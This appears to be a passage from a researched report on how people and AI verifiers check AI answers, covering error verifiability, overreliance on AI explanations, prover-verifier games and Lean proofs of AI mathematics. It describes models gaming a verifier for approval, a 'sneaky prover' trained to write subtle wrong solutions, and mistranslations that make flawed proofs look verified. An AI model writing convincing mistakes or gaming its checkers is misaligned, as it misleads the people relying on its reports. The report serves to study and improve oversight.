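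The manager could have System B do the spot checks instead of an engineer, but shared mistakes make it a weak checker. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model acting as judge marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same wrong answers itself, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models. In the manager's 300 questions, System B disagreed with only 10 of System A's 30 mistakes, so *d* is one third. If a later version of System A passed 300 checks by System B, its error rate could still be 3%, even if the overlap between the systems had stayed the same.

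System B is more useful for deciding which answers the engineer should check. The two systems disagreed on 20 of the 300 questions, and System A was wrong on 10 of those. If the manager had picked 20 questions at random, she could have expected to find about two of System A's mistakes. But System A's other 20 mistakes are among the 280 questions on which the systems agreed, and she can find those only if she also pays the engineer to check some of those answers.

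## What people catch when they check AI answers

How much a spot check proves depends on *d*, the fraction of mistakes that the checker notices. The manager might expect *d* to be high because System A names the weak joint and explains over several pages why it is weak. The explanation could help her or her engineer notice a mistake, but it could also convince them that there isn't one. Researchers have tested which of these happens, and whether people catch more mistakes when they question the system, search the web or read the original source.

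### Scoring an explanation by what it reveals

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) set out to measure *error verifiability*, their term for how well the justification given with an answer lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

The share of AI answers that people judge correctly can overstate how well they use the accompanying justifications to check them. If the model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer unread will judge 90% of them correctly. A high share can also mean that the answers were easy to judge without any justification.

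Zhu and colleagues deal with both problems by first having a reader judge each answer without its justification. They sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the reader accepted it. They then add the justifications, calculate the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the four shares.

| The answer is | Verdict on the answer alone | What the justification needs to do | Score of a reader who accepts everything |
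|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | Keep the reader convinced | 1 |
| Right | Reject | Change the reader's mind | 1 |
| Wrong | Reject | Leave the reader unconvinced | 0 |
| Wrong | Accept | Reveal the mistake | 0 |

A reader who accepts every answer scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.5, no matter how accurate the model is. A reader who decides by tossing a coin also scores 0.5 on average, and one who always judges correctly scores 1.

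The bottom row matters most to the manager because it contains the wrong answers that looked right to her. These may be rare in ordinary use, but they count for a quarter of the score. This weighting makes the score unreliable when a cell holds only a handful of answers.

To see how people use justifications, the researchers recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a math and reading test. The researchers chose 40 competition problems with a model's answers, ten for each of the study's four cells. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. The difference, about four judgments out of 152, could easily be chance. The students could also work out many of the answers themselves, so they needed an explanation less than a novice would.

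AI models judged the same answers. When they had to reply immediately, they were right 55% of the time without the justifications and 84.8% with them. This is weaker evidence that justifications help novices than it seems, because the researchers had chosen problems on which such quick verdicts would be right about half the time. When the models had some space to reason first, they reached 85% without seeing any justification, so reasoning helped them about as much as reading the justification did.

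### Better models, but no easier to check

For their other tests, Zhu and colleagues used three AI models as raters. The models' agreement with the students was moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results below come from these AI raters, and people may notice different things.

The researchers compared seven models on five sets of mathematical and factual questions. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores for error verifiability, while OLMo2-7B, a small and less accurate model, often had the highest. Most of the gap in scores came from wrong answers. The raters did about equally well with every model on correct answers to simple arithmetic problems.

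Stronger models may write more convincing mistakes, but they may also make mistakes mainly on hard questions, where an error is difficult to spot whoever makes it. Sorting answers by the first verdict corrects only roughly for question difficulty. The samples are also small, since a model that gets 95% of 200 questions right has only ten wrong answers to divide between two cells. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing identical justifications from different models as a cleaner test.

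They also followed two small models through their training, to avoid comparing models from different developers. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In the next, *preference training*, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the kind raters preferred. On school arithmetic problems, the complete process raised one model's accuracy by up to 56 percentage points, but its error verifiability hardly changed.

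Preference training seems to have made that model's mistakes harder to see. Before it, the justifications let raters catch 71.7% of the wrong answers that had looked right on their own. Afterwards the figure was 60.2%. The researchers think that preference training made all the answers more fluent, and so removed the clumsy passages that had given mistakes away. Raters still caught most of the mistakes, but the direction is worrying for anyone who relies on bad writing as a sign of bad reasoning. (A later section covers attempts to train systems to write answers that people can check.)

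### What made mistakes easier to see

Changing the style of an explanation didn't reliably help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or in simpler language. On school arithmetic, each type of rewrite lowered the scores of all three models tested.

They also tried making a model sound less certain when it was less confident. If low confidence reliably signaled likely errors, the best policy would be to hedge only the doubtful answers. In most tests, hedging every answer or none worked at least as well, and the gain was usually below 0.02. The manager could ask System A to mark the uncertain parts of its analysis, but she shouldn't assume the unmarked parts are safer.

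Two methods worked better, and both added information from outside the original explanation. For mathematics, the researchers used *reflect-and-rephrase*, in which a model compares the explanation with several other attempts at the same question, then rewrites it to point out where they disagree. Two attempts at a calculation may differ at the line with the mistake, and the method raised scores by 0.024 to 0.083. It didn't reliably help with factual questions, where a false claim can look fine in every attempt.

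The method used for factual questions, *oracle-rephrase*, splits an explanation into separate claims, has a stronger model check each one, and marks any it can't confirm. The gains were between 0.026 and 0.086. This is useful if a stronger system can check a weaker one. It doesn't help a manager who already uses the strongest system, unless an engineer or someone with a reference book checks the claims.

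### Knowing the answer or catching the mistake

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported a sandwiching experiment in which people answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and others came from QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants had only five minutes to consult. People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, which Bowman and colleagues thought had helped.

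In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that longer conversations went worse on the MMLU questions. If cross-examination explained the results, they should have gone better. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

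Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have used a much simpler strategy, answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. Say the manager knows the answers to 30 out of 100 questions about school buildings, and a system gets 70% right whether she knows the answer or not. If she answers her 30 and accepts the system's answers to the other 70, she will get 30 + 49 = 79 right, nine more than the system alone, without assessing its reasoning.

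The strategy helps less as systems improve. If the system is right 98% of the time, she gets 98.6 of 100 questions right instead of 98. She also has no way to find mistakes on the 70 questions she can't answer, which are the ones she needed the system for.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong anyway. The pattern also didn't appear for the QuALITY questions, where nobody could know the answers in advance. On those questions, people who worked with the model still did better than the model, perhaps because they could look things up in the story.

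### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, described in a longer version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants each answered four two-option questions. The model's own guess was right on three of each person's four questions.

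People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after chatting with the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had asked the model once and accepted its answer.

Half the participants first read a model's arguments for both options. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. This wasn't a clear improvement overall, but reading both arguments seemed to help on questions where the model's guess was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it should be tested in another experiment before anyone relies on it.

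Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's guess was wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the chat. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. So people probably caught about a fifth of the 192 mistakes by questioning the model. This method depends on the model being inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail with a model that was wrong in a consistent way or was good at deceiving people.

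*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do. They did worse than the same models did alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources. A model's test score may therefore overstate how well people will do with its help, even when they are free to question it.

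### Twenty minutes of research

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning for each question, and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using AI. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

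GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People with the list ended up right on 73%, and people without it on 74%. Both groups would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. If everyone used the full 20 minutes, they spent about 1,700 hours on research in total.

Their research moved people further towards GPT-4's answer when the answer was right than when it was wrong. But on average it also made them more confident in the wrong answers. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, so they concluded it must be right.

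Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But some increase in confidence is reasonable after a search that finds no error. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right, and that the manager's research exposes 10 of the 25 wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. Of the 90 answers left, 75 are right, so she should be 83% confident in each of them, up from 75%, including the 15 that are wrong.

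But her average confidence in the 25 wrong answers should still fall. She now has no confidence in 10 of them and 83% in the other 15, which averages 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose. So people probably gave too much weight to finding nothing, as if their searches were much better at exposing mistakes than they were.

The model's lists were a poor guide. Domain experts reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions it had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%. The manager might do better to ask an engineer what she should expect to find if System A were wrong about the joint, and then look for that.

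The study used two-option questions and early models, and Recchia and colleagues don't claim that more elaborate methods would also fail. They recommend comparing any new method with simply accepting the model's answers. A method will find it harder to improve on those answers when the model is stronger, because there are fewer mistakes to catch.

### Passages or explanations?

Checking should be easier when the answer is in a document the reader can open. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 members of the public and three articles about threatened animals. An AI system had extracted five facts from each article, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some with plausible false answers so that about 30% were wrong.

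One group checked the answers against the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The remaining group saw an AI-written explanation of the answer and couldn't open the article.

All three groups judged a similar share of the answers correctly, and the differences could have been chance. But the groups accepted very different numbers of answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted, *w*, can be worked out from these figures. Right answers that people accept count equally towards acceptance and accuracy, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other:

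acceptance − accuracy = 0.3*w* − 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.6*w* − 0.3.

For the group with explanations, the difference is 86.5% − 80.8% = 0.057, so *w* is about 0.6. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation, so they are approximate.

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
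| Whole article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

People with explanations accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. Accepting a system's wrong answer is called *overreliance*, and overall accuracy hid it here because most of the answers were right. People who read passages were faster than those with the whole article and caught about as many mistakes, but they rejected more right answers.

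The explanations raised people's trust in the AI system that had produced the answers, though people trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the articles or passages. Those who saw explanations may have accepted more answers, concluded that the system was usually right, and then checked it less carefully.

The researchers told people that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to false answers anyway. An AI that tried to find mistakes might have helped much more. The result is most relevant to the common situation in which a system defends its own answer and the reader mistakes the defence for a check.

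Blanchard and colleagues likewise report from other research that cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies tend to make people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations can make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

This is a reason for the manager to ask System A to show her the part of the drawing it used, not just describe it. The advantage may be smaller for complicated claims. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, when an answer combined information from several parts of the article, people with the whole article were clearly more accurate than people with explanations, and seemed to do somewhat better than people with passages. A structural analysis is more like that kind of answer than like an answer about where a study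 took place.

### Experts and planted mistakes

The engineer can judge things the manager can't, but expertise doesn't make *d* equal to 1. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI system's ratings and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the AI's ratings by at least two points and kept 26 of these planted errors for analysis.

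The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with the AI's good ratings 10% of the time. They noticed 55% of the errors when the rating was off by four points, the largest possible error on a five-point scale, and 29% when it was off by two. If a checker caught only 44% of errors, the manager could conclude from the 300 clean checks only that the error rate was probably below 2.3%, instead of 1%. The comparison is loose, because the quality of a teaching video is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other before they saw the AI's ratings.

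The experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, and in 17% of those where the AI had been about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad output without changing their ratings. But the experts had recorded their ratings before they saw the AI's, so keeping them was often the right response to a bad AI rating.

The low revision rate is more of a problem when the AI is right and the expert is wrong. In a biology video, the narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system noticed the error, but all 12 experts, who could judge teaching but not necessarily the biology, had at first accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

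The order of steps in this experiment is worth copying. If the engineer writes down which joint he thinks is weakest before he reads System A's analysis, the manager can see whether he reached the same answer independently or adopted it after reading the analysis. This takes longer, and it works only if the checker can form an opinion without the system.

### How people check in practice

People in experiments check answers because researchers ask them to. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States about what they do without being asked. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. These figures are self-reported, and people may have described what they intend to do rather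 than what they usually do.

A quarter said they compared the output with other sources, mostly by using a search engine or visiting websites. A few asked another AI system or a human expert. People were more likely to check when the subject was important, when a mistake would embarrass them, or when a client would see the work. Those who didn't check said they trusted the system, that nothing important depended on it, or that checking defeated the purpose of using AI. Some had checked at first but stopped after repeatedly finding the answers were right.

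Checking an AI's early answers and then stopping is sensible if those answers were a fair sample of the later ones. But someone who starts with easy questions and stops checking before the hard ones will have checked only the answers that mattered least.

About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this misses mistakes that look plausible. It also works better for people who know the subject. The manager would notice an absurd cleaning budget, but she doesn't know enough about snow loads to notice one that was wrong by half.

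Software developers can run AI-written code as well as read it, but they take shortcuts too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise AI coding agents. The developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. But the audits of coding benchmarks found that even tests experts had reviewed could let incomplete fixes through. Most of the developers worked for one company, so others may have different habits.

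Warning people that AI makes mistakes does little to change any of this. In the survey, 70% already thought it made mistakes at least sometimes. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, and it helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. A much more useful warning for the manager would be "System A often misreads old drawings of altered roofs", but somebody would have to test System A to find that out.

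### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

Many people who check an AI system's answer start with the sources it cites. A cited source may not exist, or it may not support the claim.

Anyone can check whether a cited source exists by looking it up. Even in law, it takes no expertise to discover that a case isn't in the database. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents that cited invented cases, and Blanchard and colleagues report that the courts treated this as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in the tool.

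Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer than checking whether it exists, and may require domain knowledge. System A might cite a real clause about snow loads that applies only to new buildings, or take a figure from the wrong column of a real table. To catch the first error, someone has to understand the clause and know whether it covers a roof from 1974. In the terms used earlier, the source's existence is exoteric, but whether it supports the claim is often esoteric.

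If the manager checks only that the sources exist, she may catch few of the bad citations. For example, System A's analysis might have 40 citations, of which two are invented and six are real but don't support the claims they are attached to. Her check would catch two of the eight bad citations, so her *d* for bad citations would be a quarter. If the system could search the web and never invented a source, the same check would find nothing wrong, and she might be reassured even though six citations were still bad.

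Even people who know a source very well can miss errors in how an AI system reports it. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, asked scientists to judge AI answers about papers they had written. The researchers and three of these experts used 68 questions and answers to draw up a list of 20 kinds of error. They then tested the list with ten other scientists, who noticed many problems with correctness and completeness unprompted. The list seemed to help them find subtler fabrications and citation errors that they had overlooked. The study had no comparison group, so a second look without the list might have helped as well.

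A statement can be accurate and still mislead. In one example, someone asked how engineers had tested a set of microphones before putting it into regular use. The answer was accurate as far as it went, but it left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons. A model developer could see only that the answer lacked detail, while the expert could name the missing test and see that the answer had confused the order of events. Checking each sentence in an answer against its source wouldn't reveal this kind of omission.

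Engineers could write a list of common errors to help the manager in the same way. She couldn't use all of it, but she could check whether each cited clause applies to existing buildings, whether the cited edition is in force, and whether the analysis mentions every drawing she supplied.

### Where did the finding come from?

A claim can be true and well supported while the account of who discovered it is wrong. Suppose System A's developer announces that the system has invented a better way to stiffen old trusses. An engineering firm replies that it had worked on the method for four years and had described its results to System A.

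Load tests could confirm that the method works, but to settle this dispute, someone would need to compare the firm's dated records with what the system received and when.

Whether the firm's results led System A to the method affects both who gets the credit and what the invention shows about the system's ability. The invention is stronger evidence that the system can come up with other methods if it found this one without those results. If the results led it there, the invention may still show that it can recognise or develop a good idea, but a principal who counted it as an unaided success would overestimate how well the system would do on a problem that nobody had already worked on for four years.

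The same thing can happen on a small scale in the manager's own conversations. If she mentions early on that a caretaker has always worried about the joint above the north door, and System A later names that joint as the weakest, she may think she has two independent opinions when she may have only the caretaker's. To find out, she can start a new conversation with the same drawings, without mentioning the caretaker's worry, and see which joint the system picks.

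## Answers built to be checked

Explanations often persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones, and the manager can't solve that by reading System A's explanations more carefully. Some researchers have instead tried to change what the system writes. One method trains it to write solutions whose mistakes a weaker checker can find. Another has it write a proof or program that a computer can check line by line. Ideally, either would let the manager rely on an answer without learning the engineering behind it.

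### Training a prover against a verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the first method on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapting a game that Cem Anil and colleagues described in 2021. They wanted to improve *legibility*, meaning how easily a person or weaker system can follow and assess an answer.

The method uses two language models. The larger one, the *prover*, writes solutions. The smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover has two roles, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover has to write correct solutions, and the sneaky prover has to write wrong ones that look correct. Each round of training has three steps:

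1. The researchers collect solutions from the provers so far, half of them right and half wrong, and train a new verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They train a new prover against that verifier. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that get high scores. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that get high scores.
3. They add the new solutions to the collection, including the mistakes that fooled the verifier, and start the next round.

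Suppose a problem says that a contractor stiffens four trusses on Monday and half as many on Tuesday, and asks for the total. In the first round, a sneaky prover might write that 4 + 2 = 7. Once the verifier has learned to catch bad arithmetic, the prover has to make mistakes that are harder to spot. It might treat "half as many" as "half as many again", so that the contractor stiffens six trusses on Tuesday and ten in total. The arithmetic is then correct, and the only mistake is the misread phrase. Kirchner and colleagues saw this kind of change, from early wrong solutions that often had several obvious mistakes to later ones with a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the words of the problem.

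In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a prover only for getting high scores from the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. With enough training, the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, although this generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds. Training a model on human approval creates the same incentive, with people in the verifier's place.

### Completeness and soundness

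Kirchner and colleagues define *checkability* by two properties:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Soundness is demanding because it covers mistakes no system has made yet. The manager would need a checker that rejected even the most convincing wrong analysis a system like System A could produce.

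In theory, the game leads to both completeness and soundness. Kirchner and colleagues consider an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, the provers respond as well as they can, and neither side can do better by changing strategy. If the provers can use any strategy, reaching this equilibrium is equivalent to having both properties.

Neural networks don't meet those conditions. They can't represent every strategy, their answers are partly random, and training may never reach the point where neither side can improve. Researchers can't fully test soundness either, because they can try only some of the possible attacks. Kirchner and colleagues settle for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of that prover's correct solutions. The verifier must also reject most of the wrong solutions that a sneaky prover finds with a limited amount of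 training.

An approximately sound verifier can still be useful. Suppose System A gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. On average, it accepts 85.5 right answers and one wrong one, so about 99% of the answers it accepts are right. If a later version of System A is equally accurate but its mistakes pass 60% of the time, the verifier accepts six wrong answers on average, and the share drops to about 93%. The manager would see the same approval in both cases, so she would have to keep testing the verifier as well as the system.

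### What happened when people checked the solutions

To test whether the method helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They first tested solutions from a prover trained only to get the right final answer. It became very good at the problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

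Over successive rounds, the helpful prover got more answers right, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did about as well with them as with the model's original solutions, even though the prover was now solving many more of the problems.

In a pilot study, the contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The study had design flaws, but the result is plausible, since mistakes that fool a small model would probably also fool a hurried person. The result is also a reason for caution, because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions. A developer who used this method would also be training a system to write subtle mistakes, and would have to make sure it never did so for customers.

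The method worked when the verifier was smaller than the prover, but not too small. A verifier trained with about a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak, and the method produced poor provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings for every size, so these limits may not be exact. But if some verifiers are too weak for the method to work, some people may be too far behind a system for it to help them.

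The helpful prover was also less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, at about 60% compared with 80% (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). Researchers call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

Whether greater legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much it improves checking. Suppose each system gives 100 answers, and a checker catches 5 of the less legible system's 20 mistakes and 30 of the legible system's 40, without rejecting any right answers. The checker accepts 95 answers from the less legible system, of which 84% are right, and 70 from the legible one, of which 86% are right. With the legible system, the manager would accept 10 wrong answers instead of 15, but lose 20 right ones. That might be worthwhile for questions about roofs but not for questions about cleaning budgets.

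The evidence covers one set of fairly easy problems with standard solutions. The contractors could probably have solved many of them with more time, so unlike the manager, they weren't novices. The training also needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that the habit of writing legibly will carry over to fields without answer keys, but they didn't test this.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

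Kim and Lee suspected that the tax arises because one model has to find the answer and present it legibly at the same time, so they split the work. They trained a *solver* only to get right answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the *translator*, has to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and has to argue for a different one. The verifier trains on the work of both translators.

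In a test on 1,024 school mathematics problems using small models, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions got 56.9% right, so translation caused almost no loss of accuracy on this measure. The researchers' version of the original game got only 22.3% right.

The accuracy result follows almost directly from the design, since a translator that copies the solver's answers will be as accurate as the solver, and this one copied them 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily, which is the more important question. They report only that the solutions became shorter and more structured. They also say that their version of the original game didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its very low score.

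The translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, which were about 43% of the total. Kim and Lee acknowledge that in these cases both translators try to get the verifier to accept an incorrect answer. If the manager used such a system, she could conclude from a clear and well-organised analysis that the translator had done its job, but she would still depend entirely on the verifier to catch the solver's mistakes.

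A translated solution isn't a record of how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues accept this, since they define legibility by whether people can tell if a solution is right, however the model found it. They suggested separating solving from translating partly because training a model's private reasoning to look good might teach it to hide its intentions. A translation may satisfy someone who wants to know whether the roof will hold, but someone who suspects that the system is dishonest would learn more from the original reasoning.

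### What a proof assistant guarantees

A deceptive enough prover might fool any verifier that is a neural network. In mathematics, a *proof assistant* can replace that verifier. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof. The computer then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, regardless of how persuasive the proof sounds.

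Unless Lean has a bug, it is sound in a way that neural networks aren't, because it won't accept an invalid proof of the statement it is given. Its weakness is completeness, since it rejects even a valid argument until someone has written out every step in its language.

Research mathematics written in ordinary prose is hard to check. In February 2026, an OpenAI model attempted ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several AI solutions that had at first looked credible.

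Before relying on a Lean proof, a principal should check whether it contains the word *sorry*, which lets a writer leave a step unproved, and whether the writer has added any axioms. Lean can list both, so this takes very little mathematics. It is much harder to check that the statement being proved means what the principal thinks it does.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the trusses in the gymnasium can each carry 7 tonnes, and the roof, panels and heaviest expected snow weigh 111 tonnes together. The manager asks System A to prove that the fourteen trusses can carry their shares, assuming that they share the load equally. It writes this line in Lean:

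`111 / 14 ≤ 7`

Lean accepts the proof, even though 111 divided by 14 is about 7.9 and every truss would be overloaded by 13%. Unless the writer specifies otherwise, Lean treats these as whole numbers and drops the remainder when it divides them, so 111 / 14 is exactly 7 and the line is true. The proof is valid, but it proves a different statement from the one the manager wanted.

She could find this mistake without knowing Lean by trying a case where she knows roughly what the answer should be. With a total of 13 tonnes, the same formula has each truss carrying 0 tonnes, which is obviously wrong. Other mistakes are harder to find this way. If the translation accidentally assumed that the snow weighed more than 30 tonnes and less than 20, Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion, because no snow could meet both conditions.

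Even a correct translation would describe only the roof in the old drawings, which don't show the duct.

Mistranslation can also hide a mistake in the written argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra to turn a wrong proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. The chatbot found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Anyone told only that Lean had accepted "the proof" would think the written one was sound.

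Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by finding a case in which a solution breaks down. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version of the proof, and according to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

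But the paper and the Lean code differ in places. One step in the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker than the paper claims. In another step, the bound and the argument for it both differ. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code doesn't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

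How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the proof. A person who only needs the final theorem can compare its formal statement with the intended one and ignore the intermediate steps. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. A mathematician who wants to use the step with *m* + 4 derivatives in new work has to check it by hand, because the Lean code doesn't support it.

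Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical texts is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that for every program, so no automatic translator can faithfully translate every possible text. A mathematician can still check whether one short theorem has been translated properly.

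### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's 2026 releases of AI-written mathematics show how hard it is for formal checking to keep up with the output. In August, OpenAI published ten results, and its model wrote a Lean proof for each, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Only about 42% of the main results in the October release had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

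OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half the results had been published without full verification.

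Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October and revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

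Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) have been withdrawn, but that counts only errors somebody has found, and nobody has reported checking a random sample. A single wrong sign led to all three withdrawals, which shows that errors can spread between papers.

Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. But the AI system that translates a manuscript into Lean may correct the sign in its translation, as the chatbot corrected the factors, and leave the mistake in the manuscript.

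Infobae reports mixed reactions from three outside mathematicians. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the texts he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

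The most famous claims remain unsettled. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are for computers to solve even approximately. Another would be a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which is connected to how prime numbers are distributed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported in October that mathematicians hadn't confirmed these claims and that the independent panel OpenAI had consulted about the release hadn't endorsed the findings. In late November, Infobae still described the results on open problems as possible advances.

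Some of the manuscripts are difficult to confirm or refute because experts can't follow them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and got the reply that the result was a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the proof, because one AI system's opinion of another's work isn't checked in Lean either.

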